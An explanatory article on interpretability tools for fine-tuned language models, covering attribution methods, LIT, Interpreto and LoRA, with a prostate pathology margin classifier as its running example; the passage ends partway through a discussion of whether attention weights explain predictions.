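# Inspection tools for fine-tuned language models: how they work on particular tasks and domains, and how far to trust them

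## What inspection tools look at in a fine-tuned language model

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words. Few organisations build one for each job. Most take a model that someone else has trained (the base model) and train it further on examples of the job, such as sorting pathology reports or completing program code. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the job is called the downstream task. The fine-tuned model may do the task well, but it comes with no explanation of how it gets from text to answer. It consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, about 110 million of them in the fairly small models discussed below. An inspection tool is software, or a small trained module, added to a finished model to examine it without changing its weights.

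The running example comes from *Diagnosing Transformers*, in which Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 2,907 prostate cancer pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco. One of their tasks was margin status. After a surgeon removes a prostate, the laboratory inks its whole surface. If tumour reaches the ink, the margin is positive, and some cancer may remain in the patient. Otherwise the margin is negative, as in 74% of the reports.

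One sample report contains the line "margin status for tumor: negative", and the classifier should output "negative". The next line gives the margin status for benign glands, which can differ. In another sample report, the tumour margin is negative but the benign margin is positive, so a model that only looked for the word "positive" near "margins" would misclassify that report.

### From a line of text to a score

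The model first splits the line into tokens, the pieces that make up its fixed vocabulary. BERT, the Google model whose design the pathology classifiers share, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. If that vocabulary contains every word in the line, the line becomes six tokens: *margin*, *status*, *for*, *tumor*, the colon and *negative*. The model splits rarer words into several tokens. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) show that BERT splits *lymphoma* into four pieces (*l-ym-ph-oma*) and *acetyltransferase* into seven. A tool that scores tokens will therefore return four scores for *lymphoma*, and someone has to choose how to combine them.

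Each token then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this case. A layer has two parts, attention and feed-forward, and each part adds its output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line:

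h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the attention output and f is the feed-forward output. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, which many inspection tools record. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) compare the stream to a shared memory because layers add to it instead of overwriting it.

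Attention moves information between tokens. For token i, an attention head computes a weight for each position j, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix that determines what gets copied, then adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The vector for *negative* at first holds nothing about the words around it, but attention can add the information that this "negative" concerns a tumour margin. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

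Hsu and colleagues classified inputs using a special token that BERT-type models reserve for classification. They added one linear layer that turns the token's final 768 numbers into a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, made-up logits of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive" give "negative" a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37), or 95%.

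Models that write text, including chatbots, end by computing a logit for every token in the vocabulary and picking the next token from the resulting probabilities. Each position can draw only on the text before it, whereas BERT-type models use the text on both sides.

Since the final vector is a sum and the last step is a matrix multiplication, each logit is also a sum, with a contribution from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this decomposition in full. A tool can use it to report each component's direct contribution to a logit. However, the model also rescales its vectors along the way, so the sum holds only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant.

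### Pre-training, fine-tuning and adapters

The weights get their first useful values in pre-training, which needs text but no labels. BERT's pre-training selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the originals. Models that generate text learn to predict each next token instead.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on labelled examples. In the pathology case, this took up to 25 passes through the training reports and about three hours on a single graphics card. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

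For a large model that is expensive, and each downstream task then needs its own complete copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, which leaves a weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

The added weights, B and A, make up a LoRA adapter. Suppose W₀ has 768 rows and 768 columns, for a total of 589,824 numbers. If B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, there are only 12,288 numbers to train, about 2% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

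BA is useful for inspection because it contains the whole change to the matrix. Anyone who has the adapter can study BA by itself or subtract it to recover the base model. After full fine-tuning, comparing the model with its base requires a copy of the original weights.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights differently. A weight matrix acts more strongly along some directions than others, and LoRA can introduce strong new directions that resemble none of the old ones. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) worked out how large an update to each layer must be before these "intruder dimensions" appear. In their largest adapters, the share of layers with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral. Full fine-tuning spreads its update too thinly to produce them. So a scan of the weights for new dominant directions might find some in one fine-tuned model and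 none in another that does the same job.

Xie and Alanwar also tie intruders to forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. This seems at odds with evidence that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. When *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several tasks in a row, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. LoRA's final average accuracy was still lower (59.5% against 64.5%), presumably because it had learned less. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings. In one of the other three, which used an unusually high learning rate, LoRA forgot most. This would fit a threshold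 effect, in which updates cause little forgetting until they exceed a certain size.

### General, mixed and domain-only pre-training

Medical text differs considerably from the web pages and books that most models learn from, and there are three common ways to handle this. The first is to fine-tune a general model directly. The second is to continue pre-training a general model on medical text before fine-tuning it, which produces a mixed-domain model. The third is to start from random weights and pre-train on medical text alone, with a vocabulary built from that text. A domain-only model of this kind represents *lymphoma* as a single token, while a mixed-domain model normally keeps the general vocabulary, which splits the word into pieces.

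Whether further pre-training a general model works better than training one from scratch on domain text has depended on how much domain text there is. In *Human-centric Metric for Accelerating Pathology Reports Annotation* (2019), a general BERT with further pre-training on about 290,000 pathology reports from one hospital beat a model trained from scratch on the same reports in four tasks out of five. Gu and colleagues had the more than thirty million abstracts in PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, and their model trained only on domain text performed much better than the further pre-trained one.

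Results from 2026 are mixed. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) continued pre-training ModernBERT, a newer general model, on medical text and compared it with the domain-only PubMedBERT. ModernBERT takes in up to 8,192 tokens at once, and PubMedBERT up to 512. Across eleven English tasks the averages were close, 78.0 against 77.0 for the smaller of their two model sizes. PubMedBERT was better at tagging disease names in short passages (82.1 against 80.1) but much worse at classifying long clinical documents (52.0 against 61.9). ModernBERT without the extra medical training scored only 48.4 on the long documents, so the longer window can't be the whole reason for the gap.

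These choices limit what a tool can find later. If a report is longer than the model's input window, its end is cut off before the model processes it, so no tool can highlight the missing words. The pathology reports averaged 471 tokens against a limit of 512, so some of them will have exceeded it. A mixed-domain classifier can also be compared with two earlier versions, the general model and the medical one, and each comparison gives a different answer about what training changed.

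### What a tool can read

A tool has four sorts of material to work with:

- Inputs and outputs. Delete *negative* from the margin line, run the model again, and note how far the probability falls. This works even when the model sits behind a web service.
- Gradients. Calculus gives the rate at which a logit would change if the vector for *negative* shifted slightly. The tool needs a copy of the model that it can run and differentiate.
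- Activations. Record the 768 numbers for a token after layer 6, say, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to see whether they already suffice to predict the margin status.
- Weights. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and look at the difference, with no text at all.

Sawant and Krejčí point out that a successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, attention weights indicate where information may have come from, but not what it was. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers alter the computation while it runs, leaving the stored weights unchanged. Ablation removes an internal component's contribution, for instance by setting one attention head's output to zero, to see what the model does without it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the model's activations to shift its output.

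The alternative to inspection tools is a model that people can follow without them. For margin status, it could be a single rule that finds "margin status for tumor" and copies the next word. This rule needs no separate explanation, but it fails on the other sample report, which has "status of excision margins for tumor" instead. A list of rules long enough to cover every pathologist's phrasing would be hard to follow. Some neural networks are also described as "inherently interpretable", but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this claim has to be tested. Researchers once described attention this way because they thought its weights showed which words matter, but later experiments cast doubt on the idea.

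### Three questions

People use inspection tools to answer questions such as why a model called a margin negative, what fine-tuning changed, and which reports the model will fail on. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, designed their browser-based program to explain single predictions and find weak spots, and let users edit an input to see what happens. Hsu and colleagues focused on fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether a given base model suited the task, how its activations moved during training, and what was wrong with the reports that ended up far from all the others.

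A good answer to one question may not help answer another. Word scores for a single report can show that *negative* mattered there, but not whether the model already connected that word with margins before fine-tuning. A comparison of weights can locate the layers that changed most without giving a clinician any information about a particular patient.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a hospital group trains a margin classifier on reports from two sites. One is a referral centre that takes the difficult cancers, so it has more positive margins. Its reports all follow one numbered template, while the other site writes free text. During training, the model can classify many reports correctly by detecting the template and leaning towards "positive" whenever it appears. An explanation tool highlights *tumor* and *margin* in a report, and a urologist is satisfied because those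 are the words a urologist would use, but the explanation is wrong because it misses the model's reliance on the template. When the second site adopts the template, the classifier starts to label clean margins positive, and the tool still highlights the same two words.

The hospital group is invented, but templates do vary. Of the two sample reports from a single San Francisco institution, only one has numbered items.

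Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The problem here was that the urologist could judge only plausibility. Testing faithfulness would require changing the model or its input and checking whether the prediction changes. For example, someone could rewrite a report in the other site's layout while keeping the findings the same.

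If people make better decisions with explanations, that doesn't prove the explanations are faithful to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions when punctuation was highlighted, and would make better decisions even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. They most fear explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, shown to someone like a judge who is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

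They ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. They don't require perfect faithfulness, which they expect nobody will achieve, because an explanation simplifies and so loses something. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next. Good results on film reviews therefore don't establish that a method is faithful on pathology reports.

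## Choosing a tool and connecting it to a model

The choice of tool depends on the question and on how much of the model the user can access. A hospital that uses a classifier through a web service may receive only a label and a probability for each report. Some services instead return an embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text. A team that fine-tuned the model itself has the full weights, and if it also kept the base model, it can compare the fine-tuned model with the base.

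The table covers the main combinations. Attribution scores how much each word contributed to an output, and concept extraction finds recurring patterns in a model's activations. The running times for both come from *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the library of the same name.

| Question | Access needed | Method | Data and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction change if the wording does? | Text only | Edit the input and rerun | One report; one run of the model per edit |
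| Which kinds of report does the model get wrong? | Text only | Accuracy on subsets ("slices") | A labelled test set; one run per report |
| Which words counted towards this prediction? | Text only, or full weights for methods that use gradients | Attribution | One report; 10–100 runs or 5–20 gradient computations, which take seconds |
| Which reports get similar vectors, and do the vectors hold a given fact? | Embeddings only | A map of the embeddings; a probe | Stored embeddings, plus labels for a probe; an ordinary computer is enough |
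| What patterns did the model learn from this kind of text? | Full weights | Concept extraction | Unlabelled domain text; minutes on one graphics card for a small run, hours for a large one |
| Does the model rely on this component? | Full weights | Ablation or steering | A set of test inputs; one more run per input for each change |
| What did fine-tuning change? | Full weights of the fine-tuned model and the base model | Compare weights or activations | No text for weights; for activations, the same text through both models |

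Someone with full access can use any of these methods, but the first two rows are a sensible place to start. Those methods need few resources and often reveal an ordinary fault, such as a mislabelled column, that would make the more elaborate methods a waste of time. Some tools cover only one row. LM-Debugger, for example, lets users change a text-generating model's internal computation and see how the output changes.

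### Connecting LIT to a classifier

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Tenney and colleagues released in 2020, handles the first three rows and the map of embeddings. A Python program holds the model and the data, and the user explores them on a web page. To connect a model, the user writes two short pieces of Python called wrappers. PAIR, the Google group that develops LIT, describes both in its official guide, *LIT Python API*.

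The dataset wrapper loads the test examples and specifies the type of each field. For the margin classifier from the previous section, the fields might be the report (text), the correct margin status (one of two labels), the hospital (a category) and the length in tokens (a number). The classifier takes only the report as input, but LIT also accepts fields that the model never receives. The hospital and the length will be useful for sorting the examples.

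The model wrapper has three parts: a description of the inputs, a description of the outputs, and a function that takes reports and returns predictions. The output description lists the labels in order and names the field that holds the correct answers, so that LIT can compute accuracy. These parts are enough to examine slices of the data and test edited reports. If the function also returns tokens, gradients, activations or attention weights, LIT adds the panels that use them.

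The user has to write the code that fetches these extras, because LIT works with any modelling framework and the location of gradients varies between models. For integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods, the wrapper must also accept embeddings as input.

An optional check at start-up compares the examples and predictions with their descriptions. It can cover the first example, a 5% sample or everything. It will catch a missing field or a label that isn't on the list, but not "negative" and "positive" listed in the wrong order, since both are valid labels.

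### Slices, edits and two models side by side

Tenney and colleagues demonstrated slices on a BERT model fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. To see how it handled negation, they searched the test set for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model classified correctly. A model that got 2% of negated sentences wrong would still get all 56 right about a third of the time, so this result doesn't rule out occasional errors.

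They then edited one of the sentences, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, as it should. Keeping "not" but changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive, which seems reasonable for "not the worst". Three versions of one sentence don't prove much, but they show that the model was responding here to "not" and to the word it modified.

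Slices can also reveal a fault that overall accuracy hides. In another demonstration, Tenney and colleagues examined how well a model worked out whom a pronoun referred to. They selected occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, then split the results by pronoun. When the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

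The hypothetical hospital group from the previous section could do the same with its two sites. PAIR's *UI Guide* describes a "facet by" control that would split the accuracy figures by hospital. If false positives cluster at one site, the user can try the layout swap suggested in that section by retyping a negative report in LIT's editor. LIT stores the edited report as a new example and keeps the original, which the user can pin to see both predictions together.

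LIT can also make edits in bulk. Its word replacer takes a rule such as "negative -> positive" and generates an altered copy of every report that contains the word. PAIR warn that the correct label may need changing too, or LIT will count right answers as errors. This is harder with pathology reports than with film reviews, because the replaced word may be in the line about benign glands, in which case the tumour margin is still negative and the label should stay the same. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the copies to check their labels.

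To compare two models, the user passes both to the same LIT server. They could be a general BERT and a medical BERT, both fine-tuned on the same reports to classify margin status. LIT's confusion matrix normally compares predictions with correct answers, but it can also compare one model's predictions with the other's. Clicking on a cell where the predictions differ selects those reports, which may be a few dozen out of several thousand and are usually the ones worth reading.

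This works less well for comparing a classifier with its own base model. The base model's wrapper can return embeddings, which LIT will plot in three dimensions, but the base model doesn't output margin labels to compare with the classifier's.

Clinical test sets are rarely too large for LIT. In 2020 it could handle about 10,000 examples at once, and PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000. LIT computes predictions for the whole dataset when the page loads, so if the model is slow, PAIR recommends computing them before starting the server.

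### Interpreto

Interpreto is for models in the format of Hugging Face, a company whose software and website many developers use to share language models. These models have a common interface, so the user doesn't need to write a wrapper. To run attribution, the user loads the model and its tokenizer into an "explainer" for the chosen method, passes in a report and the label to explain, and displays the scores as coloured words.

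By default, Interpreto explains logits instead of probabilities. The difference matters because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. In the made-up example from the previous section, the logits are 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive", so the probability of "positive" is 4.7%. If one more word in the report raises the "negative" logit to 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability of "positive" falls to 1.8%. A score based on probabilities would count that word as evidence against "positive", although it didn't change the "positive" logit.

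The part that most other libraries lack is concept extraction from start to finish, which takes four steps:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer, run a collection of texts through the first part and record the activations. For a classifier, Poché and colleagues recommend using only the special classification token.
2. Fit a "concept model" that rewrites each activation as a combination of a small number of directions, 20 in their examples.
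3. Name each direction, either from the texts that activate it most or by sending such texts to a language model and asking for a label.
4. Use gradients to estimate how much each concept affects each of the classifier's outputs.

Poché and colleagues ran the first three steps on a small text-generating model with 100 news articles in less than three minutes, using a gaming graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. They also ran all four steps on a news classifier with 1,000 articles. Some of the resulting labels aren't much help, such as "Recurring topics and formal reporting language", which would fit nearly any news article. The labels also depend on the prompt. The Interpreto library's download page, *Interpretability toolbox for LLMs*, has "No metric yet" under concept interpretations, so for now users have to judge the labels themselves.

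Poché and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that uses both halves of the library. A user is debugging a classifier that sorts text by emotion. The highlighted words look plausible, but some predictions are wrong, so the user switches to concepts and finds that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated. The model makes these errors because the data sources number the emotions differently, which mixed up the labels. The fault is realistic. A swap between two of six labels is easy to miss because most of the results still look fine, whereas a complete swap in a two-label classifier would turn 95% accuracy into 5%.

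Interpreto doesn't offer probes yet, though its developers plan to add them. It also has no equivalent of LIT's table of examples and slices, so LIT is the better choice for a first look at where a classifier fails. Interpreto makes more sense once the user has a specific group of errors to explain, or wants concept-based explanations of a Hugging Face model.

### KnowThyself

Both of those tools require some programming. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a chat window in front of existing tools. The user uploads a model and types a question. A language model (Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights) rewrites the question as a task. A router embeds the task and picks the module whose description has the closest embedding. The module runs its analysis, and the language model writes an explanation to go with the plot.

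The system has four modules. One draws attention weights, another examines activations layer by layer, a third looks up research papers, and a fourth scores generated text for toxicity and bias. In one demonstration, a user asks how a model attends to the word "she" but doesn't supply a sentence, so the system makes one up: "Maria went to the library because she needed a book." The user then asks about gender bias, and the system switches to the bias module, takes prompts from a public collection, runs them through the user's model and summarises the scores.

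This is convenient for a general chatbot but a poor fit for the margin classifier. An invented sentence about a library doesn't show how the classifier handles pathology reports, so the user would have to supply real ones. None of the four modules scores how much each word contributed to a classifier's label. A user who asked why a report was labelled "negative" would probably be shown attention weights, which are doubtful evidence of which words mattered. Routing by similarity picks the closest module even when none is suitable, unless someone sets a minimum similarity.

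Prasai and colleagues report no figures on how often the router chooses correctly or how often the written explanations match the plots. They list better routing between overlapping tasks as future work. Until such figures exist, it is safer to treat the plot as the result and the explanation as a guess about it.

### Older libraries and their upkeep

AllenNLP Interpret (2019) explained single predictions, but only for models built in the AllenNLP framework. LIT was partly a response to tools like this, which did one job or suited one kind of model. Captum, a library of attribution methods for the PyTorch framework, dates from about the same time and is still in use. Its developers have released version 0.9.0, and Anaconda's *captum* page shows an update in April 2026. According to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the developers retired the library's visual interface, Captum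 Insights, after version 0.8.0. SHAP, an attribution library from 2017, is also active, and its *Release notes* (2026) include a new version from May.

Transformers Interpret is a simpler interface to Captum, designed to explain a Hugging Face model with two lines of code. Many tutorials still point to it. Its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms, *transformers-interpret*, showed 42 open issues and no code changes for over two years when it was compiled. A new project would do better to use Captum directly, or Interpreto.

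LIT could handle text-generating models in 2020, and its developers later added scores for how much each word, sentence or paragraph of a prompt influenced the generated text, according to PAIR's *Releases*. The latest version, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), is almost two years old but still worth using, preferably in a separate Python installation so that its requirements don't clash with a newer model's.

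### Setup faults that spoil the results

Interpreto takes the model and the tokenizer as separate inputs, so a user can pair a medical model with a general model's tokenizer by mistake. A tokenizer gives each piece of text a number, which the model uses to look up a vector. With the wrong tokenizer, the model may look up the vector for an unrelated word when the text says *margin*. If the two vocabularies are about the same size, nothing crashes. The model still outputs a label and the tool still highlights words, but the result is meaningless.

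A simple way to catch this and several other faults is to run the test set through the tool and compare its predictions, report by report, with the original program's. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tool is explaining a different computation from the one in use.

Tokenizers can split a number or word into pieces that receive separate scores, which makes the scores hard to interpret. In an example about Berlin's population in the Transformers Interpret instructions, the tokenizer splits "3,520,031" into six pieces, and the last two, "03" and "1", get scores of 0.019 and −0.024. Read literally, these scores mean that "03" supports the answer and "1" opposes it. Tumour measurements and drug names can be split in the same way. Interpreto scores whole words by default, which helps with words like *lymphoma*, but a user should still check how it handles numbers with commas or decimal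 points.

**Truncated documents.** A tool can cut a report shorter than the deployed model does. The `transformer_lens.lit` package, a LIT wrapper for TransformerLens models, limits input to 512 tokens by default, regardless of how many the model can take. With the token-length field in the dataset wrapper, the user can make a slice of all reports over the limit and check whether the margin line comes before or after the cut.

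A test set can differ from the data a model receives once deployed. PAIR's example script loads two test sets for a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, one with the same kinds of writing as the training data and one with different kinds. A hospital could likewise load last month's reports alongside the original test set. Interpreto's concepts are also limited to patterns in the texts it receives, so a layout that the second hospital introduced last month won't appear among concepts drawn from last year's reports.

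**Confidential records.** LIT runs on the user's own server, but by default the server has no access controls, so anyone who can reach its address can read the reports and query the model. New examples stay in the server's memory, and users can save them to disk unless whoever starts the server disables saving. LIT can also load a report from text included in the web address, which is risky with patient data because browsers and servers often log addresses.

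Some features send text to outside services. LIT's back-translation tool, which paraphrases a report by translating it into another language and back, uses Google's cloud service. Interpreto's published examples send text to OpenAI to label concepts. Users can instead skip the automatic labels, list the reports that activate each concept most, and have someone with permission to read them name the concepts. KnowThyself can run entirely on local machines if they are powerful enough.

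## Explaining one prediction by scoring the input words

Most attribution tools display their scores as coloured words, which makes the methods look interchangeable even though they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method relies on assumptions. Each requires a definition of an absent word, another input for comparison, or some similar choice, and changing that choice can change the scores.

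### How the methods work

Attention weights require no extra computation because the model already calculates them to make its prediction. In a BERT-type classifier, the user takes the weights that connect the special classification token to every other token. BERT has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, so each input produces 144 sets of weights, and the user has to pick one or average them.

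Gradient methods use the gradient of a label's logit, F, which has one value for each of the 768 numbers in a word's vector. To get a single score, a tool can multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products:

score(i) = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂F/∂xᵢₖ

Using the gradient to score inputs works perfectly for a linear model, but language models aren't linear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple case where it fails. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output depends only on x.

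Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For text, the tool scores each word by adding up the results for its 768 numbers. The word scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, x now gets a score of 1.

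Occlusion, the deletion test from the first section, scores word i by how much the output drops when that word is removed or blanked out, F(x) − F(x without i). LIME (2016) removes many random groups of words and records the output each time. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to texts closer to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its score.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time. What a word contributes depends on which words are already there, so the method averages its contribution over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are present, and d is the number of words, then

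score(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out word i. For a 20-word sentence this takes over a million runs of the model, so tools estimate it from a sample. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind the SHAP library, showed that a linear regression like LIME's gives the Shapley values if it weights the altered texts in a particular way. The weighting matters: *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights divided up non-linear effects quite differently. Even with the regression, cost limits the use of SHAP on long texts, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

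### A worked example

Suppose a tiny model flags a line only if it contains both "margin" and "positive". Let x1 be 1 if "margin" is present and 0 if it isn't, and define x2 the same way for "positive". The model is f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Its output is 1 for a line with both words and 0 for the baseline (0, 0).

- **Gradient.** At (1, 1), a small increase in either input raises the output by the same amount, so the scores are 1 and 1.
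- **Integrated gradients.** The points on the path are (α, α), where the output is max(0, 2α − 1). For the first half of the path the output stays at zero, and so do both gradients. For the second half both gradients are 1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to the change in output.
- **Occlusion.** Without either word the output drops to 0, so the scores are 1 and 1. They sum to 2, twice the change in output, because each word gets full credit for a result that needs both.
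- **Shapley values.** Whichever word comes first adds nothing, and the next one adds 1. Each word comes first in half the orders, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.5.
- **LIME.** The scores depend on the weights. If the full line has weight 1, each one-word line 0.5 and the empty line 0.1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.8. If all four count equally, they are 0.5 and 0.5.

Attention does not apply to this example because the model has no attention heads. The table also includes a model that needs only one of the two words, f = min(1, x1 + x2).

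| Method | Both words needed | Either word enough | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | How much of the change from the baseline belongs to this input? |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | How far does the output fall if only this word goes? |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | How much does this word add on average, over all orders? |
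| LIME (weights 1, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | What is this word's slope in the best linear fit near this text? |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give the same scores for two models that follow different rules. Occlusion distinguishes the models, but when either of two words is enough for the prediction, it gives both words a score of zero. This could easily happen with a pathology report that states the margin status in a summary and again in the detailed findings. Deleting one mention would not change the prediction, so neither would appear to matter. Deleting both mentions together avoids this problem.

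Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x1 all the credit because it is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input, while the Shapley method gives each input half. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

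### Choosing a baseline

In the two-word example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1. The word "margin" now scores 0 because it is present in both the baseline and the input. The model is the same, but we are now asking why it flagged this line and not one that says "margin" without "positive".

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word's vector is zero. No real text has such vectors, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is a reasonable way to represent "no information". They also advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero.

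A margin classifier might well fail that check. Since 74% of the San Francisco reports were negative, a classifier could give a blank report a probability of, say, 0.74 for "negative". If an actual report gets 0.95, its word scores sum to only 0.21. They explain the increase over the blank report but leave out most of the reason the model chose "negative". Shapley values have the same limitation. As *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out, they explain the difference between a prediction and the average one.

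A more useful baseline for a clinician may be the same report with "negative" changed to "positive" in the tumour line. The scores then explain the difference between two realistic reports, although in this case all the credit will go to the one word that differs. To compare whole layouts, the baseline could be the same findings in the other hospital's template, if the tool can align texts of different lengths.

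The choice of baseline can even reverse a score's sign. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison in which switching from an all-zero baseline to an average one could change whether most inputs counted for or against the prediction. They don't consider this a fault in the method as long as users state their baseline.

Integrated gradients also have an easily checked numerical error, because a computer approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. With five equal steps, evaluated at the end of each, the two-word example gives each word a score of 0.6, for a sum of 1.2 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value. If a tool's default is lower, comparing the sum with the actual change in output shows whether more steps are needed.

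### Scores for generated text

A model that writes text makes a separate prediction for every token, so each prompt word has a score for each output token. The usual procedure is to keep the response fixed and work with log-probabilities. For occlusion, the effect of prompt word i on output token t is

score(i, t) = log p(token t | full prompt, earlier output) − log p(token t | prompt without i, earlier output)

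Suppose a model summarises the margin line as "Margin clear", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the two tokens. Removing *negative* from the prompt changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The word therefore scores 0 for "Margin" and log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, for "clear". The sum, 2.08, is the word's effect on the log-probability of the whole response.

A 400-token prompt and a 100-token answer produce 40,000 scores, too many to read. Interpreto, by Poché and colleagues, lets the user click on an output token to see which inputs influenced it, or add up the scores for a phrase or a whole answer. Sundararajan and colleagues got sensible results on English-to-German translation, where "und" depended mostly on "and". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps because the translation model was highly non-linear.

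The input for each new token includes the model's own earlier output. If the model has already written "clear", the advice that follows may depend mainly on that word, and *negative* in the prompt may get a low score even though it led to "clear". To explain the advice, a user has to score the earlier output as well as the prompt, then trace the important output words back to the prompt.

Some services return text without probabilities. A user can still edit the prompt and compare the responses, but sampled responses vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the user has to run each version several times. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) proposes a method for this case. It also says that most attribution methods come from tabular data and computer vision and that researchers haven't adapted them very well to large language models.

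### The dispute over attention

For several years, researchers commonly presented attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice on film reviews, news, hospital discharge summaries and other texts. Their main models were recurrent networks, common before transformers, that processed a text word by word and then combined the results with a single attention layer.

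Jain and Wallace first compared how attention, gradients and occlusion ranked the input words. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings put a pair of words in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between attention and occlusion was about 0.3. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were lower for recurrent networks because these mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, so a high weight on "waste" also gives weight to information from the words around it.

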